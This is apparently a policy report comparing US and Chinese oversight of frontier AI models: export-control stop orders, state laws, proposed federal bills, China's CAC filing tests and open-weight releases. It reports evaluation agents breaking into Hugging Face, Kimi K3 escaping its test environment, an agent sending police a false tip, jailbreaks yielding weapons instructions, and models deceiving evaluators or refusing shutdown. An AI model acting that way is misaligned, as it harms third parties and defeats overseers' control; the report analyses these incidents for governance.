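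The agency's budget is $10 million a year by its own figures, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, puts the budget at $15 million, considers that too little for systematic assessment, and calls for at least $100 million. Even $15 million is tiny compared with the resources of the companies the agency examines.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. This could bring the centre more money and attention, but it could also make technical findings easier to soften or to produce on request. If Commerce again cites the centre's evaluation to justify a letter, as it did in July, its claim will be less credible because the centre answers to the White House and publishes nothing.

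### What binds developers now

Binding rules on frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois had enacted SB 315 by October 2026. All three laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

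Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and a report when it releases a new frontier model. It has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employee whistleblowers. New York will allow 72 hours for incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute regards mandated transparency as the right starting point, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

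These rules require developers to disclose information, but not to ask permission before releasing a model. A developer can publish a careful plan, follow it, report every incident on time and still release a model whose hacking ability alarms the NSA. The risk reports that states require developers to publish could nevertheless lead to federal action, because federal officials can read them too.

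The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has less legal force but a wider scope. Trump, who signed the one-page text with six companies on 29 September, called the approach "self-policing". The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to prevent the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team is to check that the controls work, and an outside auditor is to check the company, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

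On 3 December the White House announced target dates, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The Accord does not let officials halt a model even if an auditor finds a serious problem, and as of November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

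The Accord may still have legal effects that its signatories did not intend. Voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). If an AI agent damages a hospital's records, the hospital's lawyers could ask why the agent's developer had no outside auditor when its competitors did. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making such promises, and to check them against what they tell Congress and regulators. This legal pressure comes from lawsuits filed after harm has occurred, so it does not help a government that wants to stop a release.

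### Who could stop a model under the proposed laws?

Democrats won both houses of the next Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Those majorities fall short of the two-thirds of each house needed to override a presidential veto and the 60 votes that most Senate bills need. A law on frontier models will therefore need Republican votes, Trump's signature or both. Bills that Congress does not pass by early January lapse, and their sponsors must introduce them again.

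The proposals would give the power to stop a model to quite different people.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what finding | How fast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, through recommendations that developers would generally have to carry out before deployment | Abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Within 30 days, extendable by 30 | Introduced 10 November; in House committees |
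| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Evaluators report to Commerce within 72 hours; the court then decides | Private draft as of early November |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Evaluators report within 72 hours; an order can follow | Introduced 23 July; in House committee, under revision on 1 December |
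| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Secretary | That a system has caused certain catastrophic incidents | After the incident | Introduced in the House 23 July |

The American AI Security Act, sponsored by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, is close to a compulsory version of Order 14409. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, and to information about its training and safety tests, before releasing the model or deploying a substantially modified version. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the security clearances and capacity to replace the government, the trade publication MeriTalk reported.

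If the government missed its deadline under this bill, the developer could deploy the model. This would protect companies from endless review, but an agency with too few testers could let a dangerous model through by being late. An agency running late might instead issue broad recommendations to meet the deadline. The bill's value would depend on how many competent people the government put on each review.

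Anthropic's draft would make it hardest to stop a model. It would allow a stop only when the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department could not act alone, and no other federal agency could suspend a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Developers could pay their evaluators directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which draws on Politico's reporting. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

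The company has an obvious interest in these limits, because Commerce sent it the letter and the Pentagon sanctioned it. The limits would have mattered in June, because Commerce would have had to persuade a judge using evidence that Anthropic described as verbal and narrow. The threshold might not have protected Fable 5, since a working bypass on a Mythos-class model could plausibly threaten a billion dollars in damage. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the laboratories had disclosed had caused harm on the scale of the thresholds, but the test concerns future harm, so this does not settle how often the power would apply.

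The FRONTIER Act, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the government act as quickly as it did with the June letter, but under a law written for that purpose. A new under secretary of commerce would license private evaluators, and the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or release. Companies that disobeyed would face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill would not require anyone to decide whether a model should be blocked before it reaches the public. Sexton considers this its main gap, and he also worries that evaluators paid by the laboratories will approve models without real scrutiny.

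*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

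At the most restrictive end of the debate, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up an agency to oversee it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trump is very unlikely to sign such a bill.

### What could set off the next intervention?

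Under the present framework, officials would probably respond to a worrying test result by negotiating privately with the developer before ordering it to do anything. They would ask for stronger safeguards, a smaller first release or more time, as they did with GPT-5.6. The order's benchmark measures cyber capability, so an alarming result in biology would not by itself make a model "covered", although officials could still raise it with the developer. Officials can also decide a finding is tolerable. On 3 December the White House repeated its assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA.

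The result that prompted the June letter came from outside the official tests. Sexton notes that Amazon's report went to officials who had played no part in the earlier safety evaluations. This could easily happen again, since thousands of outsiders start probing a model's safeguards on the day it is released, and any of them may find what a 30-day review missed. Another stop order seems most likely to come after a credible report of this kind about a model already on sale, if the developer disputes the report.

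AI incidents have so far led members of Congress to propose bills. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Within two weeks, two members of the House had unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Gottheimer and Lawler cited the attack when they announced another bill, which would require the government's standards institute to develop ways to track and control agents. The federal government is not known to have stopped a model in response to the attack.

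Part of the reason may be legal. An export-control letter is poorly suited to a model that does damage while its developer is still testing it, before any customer or foreigner has access. The FRONTIER Act would fill that gap because it expressly covers internal use. Washington also learns about such events mainly from the companies. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research institute LawAI calls voluntary reports insufficient and wants compulsory reporting, powers to investigate and a defined government response in place before the next major incident. The charter of the White House's Super Intelligence Force proposes examining whether laboratories should have to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The force's report is due around the beginning of February 2027.

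An incident with visible victims could end this restraint quickly. The agents of 2026 mostly embarrassed technology companies, though one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. If an agent shut down a power grid, an administration that had already switched off a model in 90 minutes would find it very hard to justify waiting for Congress.

Commerce could act most quickly over foreign access, because export law exists to control it. A restriction based on evidence that a Chinese laboratory was extracting a US model's abilities, or that a hostile intelligence service was using one, would fit the regulations better than Lutnick's worldwide restriction did. Commerce has also shown that it can address such concerns with a published rule. On 16 November it issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese AI developers rent restricted chips in overseas data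 centres, as Lau and colleagues describe. A week later it blacklisted seven South-East Asian companies, including one suspected of smuggling chips. Both moves came while Congress was heavily scrutinising the department over a scandal about Nvidia's chip sales to China.

Electoral pressure is the least direct of these triggers. In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though some were surely worried about electricity bills rather than rogue agents. The new majorities cannot order a model off the market, but they can subpoena the August framework and question the officials who apply it. WilmerHale also expects them to examine the renamed CAISI's capacity and independence.

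The president's record suggests that he responds to alarm, though with light measures. On 14 September he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning and several AI chiefs had called for a slower pace. Fifteen days later he signed the Accord. A hostile Congress could make his officials more careful about acting without reasons, but also more afraid of having missed a danger.

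### Less sudden, or more frequent?

A compulsory review would almost certainly make intervention more common, because the government would intervene in every covered release. If four developers each submitted five models or substantial modifications a year under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would carry out 20 reviews a year. It would have about three under way at a time if each took the full 60 days. By comparison, the government sent one stop order to a frontier developer in all of 2026. Most of the reviews might end in minor recommendations, but each would be a government act that delays or conditions a release.

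In return, developers would get some predictability. A company that knows about a 60-day review can plan its launch around it and warn its customers. A hospital network choosing software could also put some trust in a model that had passed, which it cannot do now because the results are secret. Sexton supports compulsory review but acknowledges that agencies can be very slow and that putting the power in the executive branch invites White House interference.

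The FRONTIER Act would do less to reduce surprise. The Secretary would need a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, which is more than Lutnick's published letter contained, but the order could arrive just as abruptly. Orders might also become more frequent, since an official with explicit authority from Congress has less reason to fear a lawsuit than one who stretches export law to cover a chatbot. Anthropic's draft would tend to make orders less abrupt and less frequent, because a judge would review a shutdown before it took effect. Under existing law, courts review such actions afterwards. The ruling against the Pentagon's sanctions on Anthropic, reported in Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, came months after the sanctions took effect.

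The effect of a new law would also depend on whether it displaced the government's existing export-control power. If Congress created a review and left export-control law untouched, Commerce could clear a model in March and still send its developer an "is informed" letter in April. Anthropic's draft is meant to prevent this by barring other agencies and requiring Commerce to go to court. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosure and access to the courts whichever legal authority he used, and Congress could override the restriction.

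## What must a Chinese model pass before release, and which dangers go untested?

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in China must first test it, file it with the CAC and wait for the regulator to accept the filing. The criteria are public, whereas those of the voluntary US review are secret. But the Chinese tests mostly concern what a model says. No binding Chinese rule requires a developer to test whether its model can break into a computer network, help someone produce a pathogen or escape its operators' control.

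### From training data to the question bank

The process is based on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires services to respect principles including core socialist values, individual rights, fair commercial dealing and non-discrimination. Article 17 applies to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which easily includes general-purpose chatbots. Providers of these services must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms before launch.

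The details are in GB/T 45654-2025, an April 2025 national standard from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains how the standard turns the broad aims of the Measures into specific criteria. The standard is formally only recommended, but it supplies the criteria for a compulsory assessment, so companies have good reason to follow it.

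Suppose a start-up in Shanghai has trained a model and wants to launch it as a homework assistant. It would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Data.** The company screens its training data. It keeps documents to show that the data set complies, that the people who labelled the data followed the rules, and that it has a plan for monitoring the service.
2. **Testing.** It checks the model against 31 listed risks in five areas: content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and the reliability of the service. This includes asking thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, which range from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination, according to Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
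3. **Filing.** It files the algorithm with the central CAC and the generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office, a double requirement that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cybersecurity 2026*.
4. **Official checks.** It submits its test results and gives officials accounts and programming access so that they can try the model themselves. Officials have not historically asked for the weights, as Sheehan explained in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.
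5. **After launch.** It monitors the service and responds to problems as they appear.

On a bank of 2,000 questions, a model could give 200 unacceptable answers and still pass. That pass mark suits a censorship test, because filters on the finished app will catch many of the unacceptable answers. It would make no sense for a test of hacking ability, because a single working attack may be enough to shut down a hospital.

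The process was slower in 2023, when companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote the rules and worked through the first approvals, Sheehan told ChinaTalk. Some companies gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial applications. He says the early approvals were essentially licences but have since become more like registration, though the tests still take up a lot of employees' time. By April 2025, 346 services had filed, according to Hogue-Spears in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*.

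### The rules cover services, not models

Hogue-Spears points out that the Interim Measures cover services offered to the Chinese public but not research or internal tools. A developer can therefore let its own staff use a powerful model for months without filing anything. If a Chinese company ran an evaluation like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it would have no service to register.

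The rules are less clear on open weights. As worded, the Measures do not seem to cover a developer that posts weights for download and runs no service in China. Zhang and colleagues cite an article in *Science*, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that describes open-source exemptions as a prominent part of the Chinese framework. But many developers also run their own chatbots, so their models are tested anyway. Another company that builds a public app on the downloaded model must file the app. These filings concern services in China and do not affect a copy that someone in Brazil downloads and retrains.

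Developers probably consult officials more than the Measures require. The ChinaTalk episode describes publishing a frontier model without warning the authorities as "very bold and self-destructive behavior". If that is right, officials usually hear about an important release in advance and have a chance to object, but this does not mean that anyone has tested the model for dangerous abilities.

### Dangers outside the 31 risks

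Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and do little to prevent catastrophes. Sheehan said in July 2026 that the filing tests "don't include cyber". In a February 2024 draft of its requirements, TC260 told providers to watch for the long-term risks of generative AI, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. But the 2025 standard does not require developers to test for any of these abilities.

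Passing the content tests does not prevent misuse. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reported that Chinese models subject to these rules still gave dangerous chemical and biological instructions when researchers used simple tricks.

A question bank mainly measures what a model is willing to say, so adding more questions would not solve the problem. A test of dangerous capability is meant to measure what the model can do for someone determined to use it. Zhang and colleagues list three methods that developers already use: asking questions about dangerous subjects, giving the model long practical tasks, and running "uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with the model and with other tools. The difference between willingness and capability matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop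 refusing. Regulators can therefore learn very little from a refusal during the official test about what the model will do a month later.

Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of its testing environment during a capability test at the UK's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to attack other organisations. None of the five areas in the Chinese standard requires this kind of test.

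### Nine releases out of 857

The missing requirements would matter less if developers ran these tests anyway and published the results, but they rarely publish any safety results. *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, an October 2026 study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, covered 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun). It found safety results published at or before launch for only nine models (1.1 percent), and at any time for 31 (3.6 percent), according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

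Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes a sample of 741 product models and 116 research models. For each model, the firm recorded the release date, the licence and whether the weights were available, then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports. A release counted only if these documents contained a figure or a substantive finding about that model, for example on harmful answers, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the developer had tested the model did not count.

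The figure measures publication, not testing. Companies submit their filing results to the CAC but need not publish them, so a model could pass every official test and still be among the study's 813 releases with no disclosure. The firm also counted each size and version of a model as a separate release, and did not apply the main model's results to the others. A company that published one report, on the largest of eight related models, would have disclosed results for one release out of eight. The study has no comparable figure for US developers, so it cannot show by itself that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones. Leading US companies do publish safety reports for some major launches.

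Of the nine documents available at launch, only three included tests of cyber or biological capability, according to Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*. This narrower finding from the study is more informative because it does not depend on how the firm counted versions. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together. When results came after a launch, the median delay was 42 days, during which anyone could have copied an open-weight model.

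In an earlier survey, Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, similarly found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations, Zhang and colleagues report. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had promised in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber abilities but has not published the results. Three Chinese companies also promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so. In all, eight of the 20 signatories, including companies outside China, had failed to publish one.

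### Official warnings have moved faster than the rules

China's official documents on severe AI risks have become much more specific since 2024. TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, a second version a year later and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. It wrote version 3.0 under the CAC's guidance, according to the CAC notice in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

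The first version focused on risks in the technology itself and in its uses, according to an analysis by the Chinese law scholar Wen Yuheng, summarised in OhmyNews's *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*. Version 2.0 added wider effects, such as those on jobs and ethics. It also introduced principles for grading risks, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists among the main changes. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in that version about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. Version 2.0 also warned that people could lose control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons.

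Version 3.0 gives much more attention to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It recommends that each agent have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, that a human approve its riskiest operations, and that operators cancel its credentials when they retire it. It also discusses models that deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse to shut down. Western safety researchers would recognise all of this but find other entries less familiar. In keeping with the double meaning of *anquan*, the document also counts threats to state ideology among the risks, and treats other countries' export controls as an inherent risk to AI because they can cut off supplies.

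The framework is not binding. The foreign ministry described it as a set of recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), and Antipov reports that it sets no mandatory thresholds for the most powerful models. However, Chinese regulators often begin with guidance and later write parts of it into standards and rules, so version 3.0 may help predict the next standards.

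The industry ministry's benchmark is also at an early stage. On 13 July 2026 one of the ministry's research centres began recruiting companies and experts to help build it (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The centre said existing frameworks did not meet the needs of safety governance. Yet its plan covers content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and again lists 31 risks in five categories, which suggests the centre started from the list in the TC260 standard. The benchmark would test resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, but the notice announces no test of how well a model can hack.

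In November, an official at the NDRC said China intended to build security measures into the development of AI. This could matter more than another test before launch, because it would cover models that have no public users yet. According to Ding and Anderson, the official promised standards and ethical guidelines, but no legislation. The State Council has indicated more than once that it is drafting AI laws, but so far China has only amended its Cybersecurity Law, in October 2025, to add language on monitoring, assessing and supervising AI risks.

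| Instrument | Status | Severe dangers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | In force since August 2023 | No tests of dangerous capability | Yes, for services to the public in China |
| TC260 standard on generative AI | Issued April 2025 | No tests of dangerous capability | Formally recommended, but supplies the criteria for the compulsory assessment |
| TC260 emergency guidelines | Issued September 2025 | Response plans for incidents such as AI-generated cyberattacks | No |
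| Governance Framework 3.0 | Issued 14 September 2026 | Deception, loss of control, misuse of agents | No |
| Industry ministry benchmark | In preparation, July 2026 | Jailbreaks and data leaks | No duty announced |
| NDRC standards and guidelines | Promised in early November 2026 | Not yet specified | Not yet |

### Would capability tests fit the existing process?

Hogue-Spears argues that Beijing could control a Chinese equivalent of Mythos by adding a few requirements to its existing filing system. Developers would disclose advanced cyber and autonomous abilities and face stricter checks when they retrained a model or connected it to new tools. The CAC could also set conditions on who may use the model. He thinks this would need new standards but no new legal theory. Sheehan expects the CAC to start by adding cyber tests to its existing ones. A CAC campaign in July against problems in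 AI apps was a small sign of this, as it led MiniMax to add safeguards against generating malicious code.

Zhang and colleagues have worked out what such an extension could look like, starting from China's system for handling emergencies. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and Chinese law divides emergency work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. TC260's emergency guidelines apply these four phases to generative AI and sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues find catastrophe prevention underdeveloped and propose adding "frontier safety policies", in which a developer names dangerous abilities in advance, says how it will test for them, and commits to specific precautions if a model crosses a threshold.

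Their proposal would require a company registering a model to file a safety policy along with the papers on training data it already submits. The policy would set several thresholds above the current model's abilities. The proposal would also add catastrophic risks to the tests a model must pass before registration, possibly using a set of tests that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, has already developed. The government could prescribe the thresholds or let developers choose their own, as California does.

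Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such tests catch only dangers someone has foreseen, and that companies assessing themselves may underreport. Companies can also drop voluntary policies that become expensive. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a reason to make such policies compulsory.

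The obvious objection to building on the filing system is that its officials are experts in censorship. Sheehan partly answers this by describing how regulators who had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022 came to understand the technology much better through years of meetings with companies. But that experience came mostly from content tests, and judging an answer about Chinese history is very different from judging whether an agent can work its way through a bank's network. Kevin Xu, who appeared with Sheehan on ChinaTalk, said Mythos-class models differ from others because they can carry out 10, 20 or 50 steps over hours or weeks. Testing for that takes security engineers, realistic copies of computer systems and plenty of computing power.

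Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in September that China urgently needed regular specialist tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. CNR reported his remarks in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). A regulator that still lacks routine tests of guardrails is probably some way from measuring a model's offensive hacking ability. The CAC's provincial offices, which receive the generative AI filings, would find it harder still.

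The CAC could rely on specialists for some of the work. In 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, examined 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without training could get complete attack code. Another expert quoted by CNR said that the assessment system already combined companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. But China does not seem to have a national body whose job is to provide such specialists. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself as of June 2025, though its role may have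 grown since.

It is harder to tell from the legal texts whether the CAC has a mandate to refuse a model because it is good at hacking. The Measures list values and rights that a service must respect, and a model could satisfy most of them and still be very good at hacking. A company could object that the CAC had no published ground for refusing its filing, but Chinese companies seldom have much to gain from such an argument. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* explains that the CAC issues licences and penalties but lacks many of the formal duties of transparency and accountability that apply to other Chinese agencies. The CAC's order to MiniMax suggests that it will act against malicious code without waiting for a new standard.

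Other agencies may want the job too. When Chinese companies and local governments rushed to use an open-source agent called OpenClaw in early 2026, the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that attackers could take over the agent, and central regulators restricted its use in state firms and government agencies. They reacted quickly to a danger unrelated to censorship, but they limited who could use the agent and did not test it before release. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, cited Claude Mythos as a sign of a new phase in cyberattacks and called for a platform to supervise AI safety, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. He listed political security as the first risk and cyberattacks as the second.

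Beijing therefore has a working process for reviewing models, companies that are used to it, and at least some of the technical skill it would need. The additions, which Hogue-Spears calls a short list, would still leave a gap, because the filing applies when a company launches a service in China. If a developer publishes its weights on Monday and files its Chinese app on Friday, even an excellent cyber test of the app comes four days too late. To close the gap, Beijing would have to require the test before the weights are published, which would change the rule's scope as well as the list of tests.

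## Why has Beijing let powerful open-weight models be published?

Chinese officials have several reasons to like open-weight models, and the companies that publish them have their own commercial reasons. Kimi K3 is the best case for telling these motives apart. Moonshot AI unveiled the model on 16 July 2026 and at first offered it only through its own platform. Xi Jinping praised openness in a speech in Shanghai the next day, and Moonshot posted the weights on Hugging Face on 27 July. No Chinese authority is known to have objected in those eleven days.

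K3 was a strong model. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's R1, which had alarmed US investors in January 2025. In Moonshot's own tests, it generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but lost to Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Outside rankings also placed it near the top. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) puts it second only to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work done by AI agents. In August, it trailed only two Claude models on the Vals Index, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). These rankings mostly measure useful work rather than hacking, where the US–UK analysis put top Chinese models well behind.

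### What Xi endorsed

Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time, Vaid (2026) reported in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he made four recommendations to the world's governments. The first was to encourage "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". The second was to keep AI secure and controllable through laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The other two concerned respect for different cultures and a larger role for the United Nations. Near the end, he called for better measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known mention of that risk specifically in connection with AI.

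Many listeners heard Xi's speech as a commitment to open release. Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, said in *Kimi and Xi* that his first impression was that Xi was taking a public stand for keeping AI open. The timing encouraged that impression, since Moonshot had promised the day before to publish K3's weights. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China also found the endorsement notable, because people had begun to doubt that Chinese companies could afford to keep giving models away. But Schneider had reservations, and compared the speech to the one Xi gave at Davos in 2017, which presented China as open for business shortly before Beijing began putting economic pressure on South Korea.

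Webster argues that Xi's speech did not settle the matter. He notes that the phrase about open source dates from a 2017 national AI plan, whose drafters could not have had today's language models in mind. He also sees the first two recommendations as a version of an old party formula that gives development and security equal weight without admitting any need to choose between them, so he thinks the speech left that balance undecided.

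The text fits Webster's reading better. Xi did not mention model weights or frontier models, and he made no promises about what companies could publish. His sentence on open source appears in a passage about economic growth, next to the upgrading of traditional industries, while the passage on security lists the systems he wants governments to build. Schaefer takes the endorsement seriously but still expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish, which is close to Webster's forecast.

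Still, the speech probably made it harder to stop K3's release. An official who blocked the weights in the following ten days would have had to explain why Xi's praise of openness did not apply to the year's most prominent Chinese model. Xi had also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which sounds like a complaint about US export controls. China would have invited the same complaint if it had suddenly banned foreign downloads.

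Aqib Zakaria, a ChinaTalk writer, argues that Chinese officials tend to treat AI like the internet, as something to spread widely and protect with good cybersecurity. That would explain why Xi could ask for openness and control together. Americans who expect a single model to cause a catastrophe see a contradiction between the two, but someone with this outlook does not.

### Borrowed computing power

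An AI company needs computing power both to train a model and to run it for customers, and open weights help mainly with the second. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after K3's launch because it could not keep up with demand. Once the weights were public, other companies could run K3 on their own machines. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven of them selling access through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day of the release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that this has an "amplifying effect", because the developer gets to use capacity that others have paid for.

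Outside programmers also adapt and improve published models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes this as compensating in software for hardware that China cannot buy. But a company in Texas that hosts K3 for its own customers does not give Moonshot any chips to train its next model. The release can help Moonshot get chips only indirectly, by bringing in fees and investors.

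The best-known figure for the shortage is unreliable. Cheung and Wang write that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only five percent of US computing power. They cite a copy of the remarks posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. A reporter for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, who saw minutes of an investor meeting, described a narrower claim that DeepSeek had achieved comparable results with about one-twentieth of the computing power of leading US AI companies (Zhang, *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*). Both accounts probably go back to the same remark, since one-twentieth is five percent, but Yicai's version is about one company's computing power, not the whole country's.

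Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Yicai published its story, and Bloomberg had not verified them in a report carried by Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek suspended a new fundraising round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his remarks. This suggests the leak had some basis, but it doesn't confirm any particular number.

Spending figures give firmer evidence of a gap between the two countries. The four largest US technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion, according to a US congressional commission that Cheung and Wang cite. Spending is only a rough guide to computing power, partly because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. But a gap of almost nine to one is large enough to make borrowed capacity attractive, regardless of what Liang said. Chan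 adds that the shortage of computing power does not fully explain why Chinese developers publish their weights.

### Chinese chips and offline users

Published weights also help Chinese chipmakers. A chip needs software that breaks a model's calculations into operations the chip can carry out quickly. Programmers around the world have spent years improving Nvidia's version, CUDA, which is one reason customers stay with Nvidia. A Chinese chipmaker that has the weights of a popular model can run it, find out where its chip is slow, and improve the software or the next chip without the model developer's help.

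DeepSeek has designed its models with Chinese chips in mind. In August 2025 it released one in a number format intended for the next generation of those chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its spring 2026 model running on the day it came out, according to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026). According to the leaked minutes reported in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang told investors that DeepSeek buys Huawei chips mainly to support a domestic hardware industry.

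Publication may matter less here than it seems. If eight companies had the model working on the first day, they had probably received it privately beforehand. Publication does let a small chipmaker with no connections at DeepSeek work on the same model as Huawei, but it lets Nvidia do so too. According to the minutes, the main constraint on Huawei's most advanced systems is production capacity, which better software does not expand.

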